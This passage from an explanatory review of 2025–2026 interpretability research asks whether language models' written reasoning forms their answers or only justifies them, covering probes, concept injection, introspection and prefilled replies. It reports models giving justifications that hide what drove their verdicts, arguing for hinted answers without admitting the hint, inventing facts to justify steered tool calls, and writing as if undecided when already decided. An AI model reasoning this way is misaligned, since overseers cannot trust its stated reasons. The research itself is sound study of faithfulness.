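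blind spot = 1 − (success with the mistake in the model's turn / success with it in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of mistakes in its own turn, but from 79.3% when the next word was "Wait".

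In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Tsui also found an internal direction that distinguishes mistakes in the user's turn from mistakes in the model's own turn. Shifting the model's internal state along this direction, towards the state produced by a user's mistake, made the model correct more of the mistakes in its own turn. The word "Wait" hardly shifted the state in this direction, so it presumably works by a different mechanism.

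Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. The typical answer in ordinary post-training datasets contains no words of self-correction, whereas answers written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 answers from reasoning models reduced its blind spot on a maths test by 76%, although nearly all of those answers were about other subjects. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't have been what prevented the corrections. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that methods like this improve self-correction without explaining why writing a token makes an error in it harder to detect.

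Tsui wrote the mistakes into the model's turn, so the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch. Every prompt in the main test also contained a mistake, so a word that made the model doubt everything would score well. Testing whether "Wait" improves judgement would require adding it after correct answers too.

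### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on most of Tsui's tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, did slightly better on two of the three tests when the mistake was in its own turn. Developers trained these models with reinforcement learning or on the reasoning of models trained that way, and catching a mistake partway through raises the chance of reaching the right answer.

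Reasoning models seldom change an answer after writing it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. The models used 17–48% of their tokens after the first of these points, checking their work. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. This checking raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

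Reflections that confirm an answer aren't necessarily useless, since a good check should confirm a correct answer. The real failures are the reflections that repeated a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues counted only what came after the first candidate answer, so their figures exclude any mistakes the models caught before that point.

A training experiment suggests where the benefit comes from. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six. The longer solutions improved final accuracy by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Practice with reflection seems to have made the models better at solving problems more than at revising their answers. (Whether written reasoning reflects a decision that the network has already made is a separate question.)

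More checking doesn't reliably help small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models tend to be less accurate when they write longer self-corrections, whether or not they've had reasoning training. Harder problems may cause both the longer corrections and the errors, so this doesn't show that the extra text lowers accuracy.

A model may also check its answer with the same misconception that produced it. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge their own answers as true or false. On school science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's self-judgements separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.56 for the average token probability. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 0.67 and 0.59. The self-judgements of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B,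 were no better than chance on the misconception questions, at 0.49 against 0.61 for token probabilities. However, Phalod read each judgement from the next token alone, so the reasoning model could not reason first.

Self-evaluation can make a position more consistent without making it sounder. For example, an assistant that wrongly believes employers always prefer numbers to enthusiasm will use the same belief to review its verdict on the cover letters, and will therefore approve the verdict.

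### How far these results reach

Experimenters can read and change internal vectors only in models whose weights they have. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Gemini models only by prompting them and examining their outputs. The main results here come from Gemma 3 27B, Magistral Small, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all released between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are more than a year newer and far more capable.

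The age and size of these models matter a great deal for judging how well a current assistant evaluates its own output, but hardly at all for refuting the general claim that a transformer cannot do so. Gemini Pro gained little from reviewing its answers, and Stav and colleagues suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning towards the first one. If so, a test that starts from the finished answer will increasingly miss the evaluation, which happens earlier.

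## Testing whether written reasoning forms the position or follows it

A reasoning model may write several hundred words about the two cover letters before it names one. It may need those words to reach its verdict, or it may already have a verdict by the end of the user's question and use the words to defend it. The text can look the same in both cases, so researchers compare it with what they can read from the network at successive points.

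### What written steps add to the computation

A result computed in a late layer can return to the early layers only as a written token, so each token gives the model another pass through the whole network. A 60-layer network that writes 200 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 12,000 layers of computation in sequence before it answers, instead of 60.

The extra steps help most when a state changes many times, because tracking all the changes in one pass can take more layers than a transformer has. Suppose a long list of moves rearranges five cups in a row. A model that answers at once has to combine all the moves in a single pass, but one that writes down the order of the cups after each move has to apply only one move at a time.

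Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which leaves out the cups |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Any process that moves between a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
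| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claims about what a transformer cannot do depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The claims about what it can do assume slightly idealised forms of attention and normalisation, and they don't show that training will find suitable weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a tighter result for the second row, which is that a transformer with softmax attention that takes a logarithmic number of steps is in the same class as one that takes none.

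*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for school mathematics. A transformer of fixed depth could evaluate any arithmetic expression in one go only if its size grew faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. But a transformer with only five layers can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out the working, for example by turning (3 + 4) × (9 − 7) into 7 × (9 − 7), then 7 × 2, then 14. The difficulty comes from the number of steps that depend on earlier results, rather than the amount of arithmetic.

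These proofs compare the best possible transformers with and without written steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a newer result that applies to any trained transformer. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling when its reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as filler. For a version of the cups problem with 60 possible arrangements, the ceiling on long lists is one in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers that had learned to solve the problem in writing fell to chance when the experimenters erased their written steps.

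Erasing the written reasoning of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition maths problems. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did no harm, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. The finished reasoning usually includes a sentence that states the answer, which makes it less surprising that shuffling the sentences did no harm.

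So a model needs the written reasoning to solve some tasks. The theorems don't require that text to describe accurately how the model reaches its answer, or even to be readable. They also have little bearing on the cover letters, which are short and call for one comparison, so a model might well reach a verdict on them in a single pass.

### Reading the answer partway through

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested when the answer becomes available in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to find out the model's eventual answer by three methods:

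- They trained a probe to read the answer from the activations so far.
- They cut the reasoning short and forced the model to choose an option.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the writer had settled on, if any.

If the probe and the forced answer give the model's final answer long before the reader can identify it from the written reasoning, the model is writing as though undecided when its answer is already available. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

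The experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy later. On the science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The next table gives the average difference between an internal method's rate of improvement and the reader's. A value near zero means the text kept pace with the model's internal state.

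| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very sharp in DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker in GPT-OSS.

One recall question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90% to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence never moved. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2. At the 38th step the model noticed that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe changed together. (Across the recall questions, backtracking and similar turns were about half as frequent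 when the probe was confident throughout.)

The reader was allowed to reply "N/A" so that it would not solve the question itself. The gap therefore measures how long the text goes without revealing its conclusion. A well-informed person might have guessed the answer to an easy question just as early.

A single forced answer doesn't show whether a model has settled on a position. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being able to give the right answer when asked from having an answer that stays right at every later point. Only the second resembles a settled position, and a tester has to force an answer repeatedly to establish it.

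In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence, using three open models on maths, logic and science problems. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Before the jump, the model often held one or more different answers with some confidence and then dropped them, which looks like genuine revision. The answer hardly changed after the jump, although the text still contained hedges and rechecks. The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

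The text after the jump has some effect on the answer, so Scalena and colleagues go a little too far in calling it all epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers in this later text, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, against 61% when they corrupted the earlier text. But when they corrupted half the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs.

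They also found that the timing depended more on the model family than on task difficulty, which seems to conflict with the DeepSeek-R1 results. The problems they chose may explain some of this. They dropped every problem the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the questions where one would expect the model to have an answer at the start.

### Decisions that precede any reasoning

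In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, rather than its answers. They trained linear probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, at the last position before the reasoning begins. The probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

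Some of this accuracy may come from the prompt. The list of tools can be empty in one benchmark and may contain nothing relevant in the other, so a probe that detected only an unsuitable list would predict many decisions not to call a tool.

The experimenters then steered the models along the direction that separated the two decisions. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 examples each:

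| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The range is 11% to 79%, though the paper's abstract gives the lower end as 7%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task produced no flips.

When steering flipped a model's decision, its written reasoning changed too. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play songs. With steering, it wrote reasoning that ended in setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in the reasoning. They agreed on 58 cases where steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into making a tool call on When2Call, and in 53 of those they found invented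 facts or intentions. When steering instead stopped the model from making a call, the reasoning more often showed long hesitation or wavering.

As with the steered verdicts described earlier, the model's fluent argument for an imposed decision doesn't show that it normally decides before reasoning. The steering continued while the model reasoned, so it could have affected the reasoning or the final choice, not just what was in the network beforehand.

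### When a probe detects only the next word

Suppose the assistant is partway through its reasoning and about to write "the second letter sounds warmer, but the first has evidence". Just before "second", the network must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe might detect "second" at that point, and a tester might report that the model had decided on the second letter when it was only about to mention it.

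Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on multi-step puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict which candidate the model would name next and one to predict its final answer. Each position came immediately before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had mentioned its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time and the probe for the final answer 22.1%, compared with about 19% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result.

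The probe could eventually read the final answer, but only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

To check whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. The probe therefore would not have missed a signal of that kind and size, but it could have missed one in a different form.

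They then found the opposite pattern in another setting. Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions with its reasoning mode on, and the probe could use all the text so far. The probe read the final answer much better than the next option (63 percentage points above baseline, compared with 23), and could read it even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. This result addresses another concern about early probes, that they detect the correct option rather than the one the model will choose.

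Han and colleagues say they cannot tell what reversed the order, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. They tried to vary these separately, but some probes failed to train.

### A decision that appears during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A baseline using only the conversation text scored 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

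That last figure can mislead, because by then the written reasoning often reveals the decision and the probe may only be detecting it from that text. The low score at the start is more informative, although a linear probe can miss a decision that the network represents nonlinearly.

For this reason the experimenters also interfered with the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without any reasoning, the model spoke almost every time, and disturbing the format was evidently enough to push it towards that behaviour. The first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made after full reasoning. Mendi and Bent conclude that the content of the reasoning has a modest effect of its own, which a test without filler would have exaggerated.

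They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning first. Its decision was readable at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, as expected, since the model is about to write the decision there. This version made better decisions than the one that reasoned, so whether a model needs to reason before it decides can depend on its training as well as on the task.

### What reconciles the results

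Whether written reasoning forms a position or follows it depends a good deal on difficulty, meaning whether the network can settle the question in one pass. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's answers from its activations on 12 tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. As the model worked through the list, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the last digit, then exceeded 90%. On simpler questions, the early activations contained a rough indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a plan.

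The other studies mostly fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 could recall the answer to a history question but had to work through the science problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on Han and colleagues' puzzles when it had to answer directly, so there was probably no early answer to find. It is often obvious from a list of tools whether to call one, but harder to judge when to interrupt a conversation.

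The results also depend on the type of probe. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on a single token performed near chance within the reasoning, and that only probes that learn which earlier tokens to draw on succeeded. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a network stores results and retrieves them later, so a probe on one token may miss an answer stored at another. Single-token probes worked for tool calls because the experimenters placed them at the end of the prompt, where the network is preparing its response.

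Differences in controls explain some of the remaining disagreement. A high score is more informative when the tester has measured what can be predicted from the text alone and from the next word, and has checked cases where the model is wrong. None of the studies discussed here applied all these controls to the same model and task. Difficulty is therefore the best-supported explanation for the different results, but it has not been established.

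### Whether the written reasons are the ones that operate

A stated reason affects the verdict if the verdict would change without it. Stated reasons can easily be made to fail this test, even when the model reasons at length. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts, with labels showing who had written each one and when. For explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% when the experimenters swapped the labels. For short stories, the figures were 77% and 61%. Gemini's shifts were smaller, at 16 and 4 points.

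The justifications cited clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned the labels. A date could be a fair reason to prefer one explanation to another, but then an accurate justification would have mentioned it. However, the required format put the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have produced the verdict. The experiment tests justifications written after the verdict, and reasoning written beforehand might reflect the basis for the verdict more accurately.

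There is evidence that reasoning written before an answer can also follow the position instead of forming it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied prompts that hint at an answer. A model given such a prompt sometimes argues for the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Probes on the model's activations from before the reasoning predicted when this would happen about as well as another language model that read the whole text.

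A model can also abandon an early answer because of later text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models without reasoning training. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, probes could predict a model's answer almost perfectly before it wrote any reasoning. Yet when the experimenters substituted reasoning that supported the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

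As of late 2026, written reasons are useful evidence about what a model is doing on problems it can't solve without them. On easier questions, they may be justifying an answer the model reached some other way, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether they are.

### Value judgements and the cover letters

Most of these experiments used questions with correct answers or choices between actions. In the early-decoding test closest to a value judgement, Cox and colleagues had models judge whether a piece of social behaviour was acceptable. In all five models, a probe predicted the verdict before the model wrote its reasoning, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. Reasoning changed the models' accuracy on this task by less than three percentage points. On logical deduction, where reasoning usually helped, the probes' AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

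This suggests that models can reach simple moral verdicts before they write any reasons. But the task has recorded right answers, and a probe could succeed by detecting that people generally disapprove of the behaviour. We can't infer from this result what happens when thoughtful people disagree.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports the experiment most like the cover letters. Small open models judged which of two responses was better, with each pair shown in both orders. The paper compares the verdict a model gave when forced to answer immediately with the one it gave after writing freely. On 924 pairs, the model would not have opened with a verdict unless forced to. Its immediate verdict on these pairs flipped with the order 89.7% of the time, because it picked the same position in both orders, nearly always the first. After writing, its verdict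 flipped 47.5% of the time.

In those cases there was apparently no early judgement for the forced answer to uncover. Writing made the verdicts more consistent, removing almost half of the flips, but accuracy on these pairs was still near chance. Even when a model opened with a verdict, its argument sometimes led it to the other response, on up to 5.5% of pairs depending on the model.

A model that gives a wrong verdict may still contain the relevant information. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 64 open models as judges and found that a probe could often recover the response people preferred when the model's own verdict was wrong. Whether the models used that information is unknown.

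If one of the two letters is clearly better, the assistant probably has a verdict before it starts to reason, and its reasoning will mostly defend that verdict. If the letters are close in quality, an early reading of the verdict may reflect the order of the letters, and the reasoning may determine the final verdict. The verdict can be an evaluative position in both cases, since it doesn't matter whether it forms before or during the reasoning.

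To test whether the reasoning forms the verdict or follows it, a tester could read a probe and force a verdict at several points in the reasoning, with the letters in both orders, and compare the results with a probe for whichever letter the model is about to mention. The tester could also check the stated reason by deleting the cut in invoicing errors from the first letter and asking again. If the model still prefers that letter and now praises its tone, the invoicing figure probably didn't decide the verdict, and a user who had argued against that figure would have been disputing the wrong reason.

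## Testing whether the model can report its position and disown words it did not choose

Asking the assistant whether it has a view on the two cover letters doesn't produce good evidence either way. If it says that it prefers the first letter, it may have learned to say so from people who describe their opinions. If it says that it is an AI and has no opinions, it may have learned that from examples of how an assistant talks. A model can also deny having opinions while in a state that affects its behaviour. For example, the OLMo model that cleared its negative steering did so while writing that it had no personal experiences.

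A more useful test changes the model's internal state without changing the words in front of it, then checks whether the report changes too. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes. "I am a transformer" is accurate, but a model can learn to say it without inspecting anything.
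- The dependence runs inside the network. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea may only have read its own output.
- The network registers that it is in the state before it says so. An urge to say "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" without any such recognition.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

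Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's internal vector just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average vector for 100 other words. He used the difference as the vector for bread and made 49 more the same way. In each trial, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so half the time. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added one of the 50 vectors to the model's internal vectors, starting just before this question and continuing until the end of the reply.

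Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It had to report noticing something before or while naming the concept, so saying "bread" and then calling it an injected thought did not count. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If the true false alarm rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials would be less than 5%.

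The model's "yes" is more informative than its mention of bread, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread but gives it no obvious reason to answer yes. To check whether the injections simply made the model say yes to any question, Lindsey repeated them with 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often. Saying yes might also have been just a way to bring up bread, so he tried a prompt that let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

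The result depended heavily on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection. He also warns that the model may have invented the other details in its successful replies, such as calling one injected concept unnaturally intense. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none named the right concept more often than it raised false alarms.

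### Detecting an injection after it has ended

Lindsey was still injecting the concept while Claude answered, so Claude could have been reacting to the ongoing injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled this out in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept vector in the middle third of the network while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector and asked the model about an injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the stored keys and values could carry a trace of the concept.

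At first the model seemed not to detect the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The experimenters then added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from an earlier layer by the matrix that normally produces the logits. This roughly shows what the network would output if it stopped at that layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. A network can therefore contain strong evidence of an injection and still answer no.

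One possible reason is a trained habit of denial. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise work by Macar and colleagues, who found that deleting Gemma 3 27B's internal directions linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If the same habit affects answers to questions about opinions, "I have no opinions" may reflect the model's post-training more than the cover letters.

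The document didn't help every model. With it, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, but Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen-32B's best result was 84%, when the experimenters replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. Falsely telling it that they had fine-tuned its weights made little difference, so it probably couldn't detect what they had done to it. Injections also shifted its answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

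Pearson-Vogel and colleagues next asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, and used the logit lens to read its choice. They measured success as mutual information, which is how much the choice reveals about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and guessing would give 0. The explanatory document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66. With that prompt, the reading at layer 62 correctly identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread.

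### Noticing something without knowing what it is

A stored trace of "death" could make the model more likely to give the number next to "death" without recognising that anyone had put the trace there. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in 4–54% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 1–14%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

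When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the experimenters had injected. The same model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. If Qwen could partly detect the injected concept, it should make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread", but its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words.

Other evidence also suggests that noticing an injection is separate from naming the injected concept. Stopping the injection before the reply began hardly affected detection, but for injections at later layers it greatly reduced mentions of the right concept. When the experimenters injected concepts at layer 35, the model had often committed to "yes" or "no" by the first token, but wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and right ones about 43 words in. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice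 something unusual and work out what it is later, by other means.

The evidence that models notice injected thoughts is also partly suspect. At many layers, injections made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often at those settings when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a genuine effect at some layers. Singh and colleagues found that models cannot reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to the input, as one would expect if they were detecting anomalies in general.

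Lederman and Mahowald point out that reports of preferences may work differently. If they work the same way, the assistant could correctly report that it favours the first letter but explain this with the reason people most often give, rather than the one that caused its preference.

### Words that someone else put in the model's turn

Developers, and sometimes users, can write part of a model's reply for it. This is called prefilling. The network receives prefilled words as tokens, just like words it has chosen. If nothing but the text carried over from one token to the next, the model could judge whether a prefilled word suited the conversation, but it would have no earlier plan to compare the word with. Prefilling is therefore the best available test of the idea that a model merely continues text.

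Lindsey gave Claude a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word came to mind. He filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

This answer alone is weak evidence, since "bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about a painting and an apology is a likely continuation. In the decisive condition, Lindsey left the text unchanged but injected the vector for "bread" while the network processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude then became much more likely to accept "bread" as intended and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

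He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and ran several controls:

- Injecting an unrelated concept gave a baseline for the effect of any disturbance.
- Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, during the user's question, did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to repeat the sentence checked that the injection had not simply overwritten its text.

Lindsey infers that the model compares a word with what it was about to write, which he calls its prior intention. In the KV cache, this would be a stored prediction that later positions can read, like the stored confidence in Gemma. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, at a layer slightly past the middle. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

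A simpler explanation is that the injection made the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" looked like a reasonable response. The controls don't fully exclude this, and Lindsey accepts a spectrum between recalling a prediction and working it out again from stored information. In both cases, the model's answer about its own word depends on an internal state that the text does not contain, so the result is evidence against pure continuation. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because Claude could not tell that the supposed intention came from the experimenter.

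In the cover letter case, a tester could insert "the second letter is stronger" into the assistant's reply, then ask whether the assistant meant it. To tell whether the assistant was recalling an earlier verdict or comparing the letters afresh, the tester would also have to change the vectors stored before the inserted sentence and see whether the assistant's answer changed to match.

### Reading what a model is disposed to say

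Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model can put into words, whether or not it does so. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to the vector h at one layer and position t would affect the network's final vectors at that position and every later one t′. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

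J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

W is the matrix that produces the logits. The result is a ranked list of words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Averaging matters because a state might lead to a word in one text without representing that word in general.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby". They also split concept vectors into a part the lens could read and a part it could not. The readable part made up only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part.

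Gurnee and colleagues compare these readable states to the global workspace, which in a theory from neuroscience makes a small selection of information available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache highlight an experiment in which swapping "Spanish" for "French" in these states made Claude say that a Spanish passage was in French, although it went on writing in Spanish. A model's report can therefore be wrong about what controls its more automatic behaviour.

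Base models have such a workspace too, but post-training gives it the assistant's point of view. In one example, a user who had taken Tylenol wrote that all their pain was gone. Halfway through that sentence, the lens on the post-trained model showed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. On the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model was assessing the situation before the user had asked for anything, so a verdict on the cover letters could form just as early.

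The lens readings also changed with the role the model was playing. When Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but not when it played the default assistant. Neither word appeared in the base model's readings. Sonnet 4.5 seems to register when its words belong to someone other than the default assistant, which bears on whose position a verdict is.

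### The "BUT" after an unwanted choice

Gurnee and colleagues then asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. When it had a clear preference, they prefilled its reply with the other option and applied the lens immediately after the words "Option A" or "Option B". The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens output.

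They compared this with three other kinds of prefilled answer. The model's preferred option tested whether "BUT" was a response to any firm choice, a wrong capital city tested whether it marked any false statement, and a campaigner against the cost of living choosing to raise food costs tested whether it marked any choice that clashed with someone's values. "BUT" was much weaker in all three cases, and also in the base model when it received the same unwanted choices. Other words of conflict, such as "false" and "despite", were less specific, because they also appeared after the factual errors and the campaigner's choice.

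The text that followed gave almost no hint of this:

| Prefilled answer | What Sonnet 4.5 usually did next |
|---|---|
| The option it did not prefer | Argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11% |
| A factual error, or the campaigner's mistaken choice | Corrected the answer or ended its turn, and argued for it in only 3% of cases |

In the one remaining case of an unwanted choice, the model's only backtracking was a statement that it had no preferences. Gurnee and colleagues interpret "BUT" as an objection inside the model that does not appear in its output.

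This is good evidence that a preference can survive inside the network while the text argues the opposite. A reader of the replies alone would probably conclude that the model would defend whatever text appeared in its own turn. But an evaluative position has to shape later output, and here the output nearly always followed the prefilled words. The preference was not stable in the output by the definition used here, because further text overrode it without giving a new reason.

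The lens also gives stronger evidence that "BUT" is present than of what it means. The lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, so "BUT" might reflect a tendency to hedge when the model defends an option it doesn't favour. That would still require the network to distinguish favoured options from unfavoured ones, but it would not be an objection. Removing the "BUT" direction and then asking the model whether it meant its choice would help separate these explanations. If the direction contributes to disowning a choice, the model should accept the prefilled option more often once it is removed.

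### Changing conduct by training the model to explain itself

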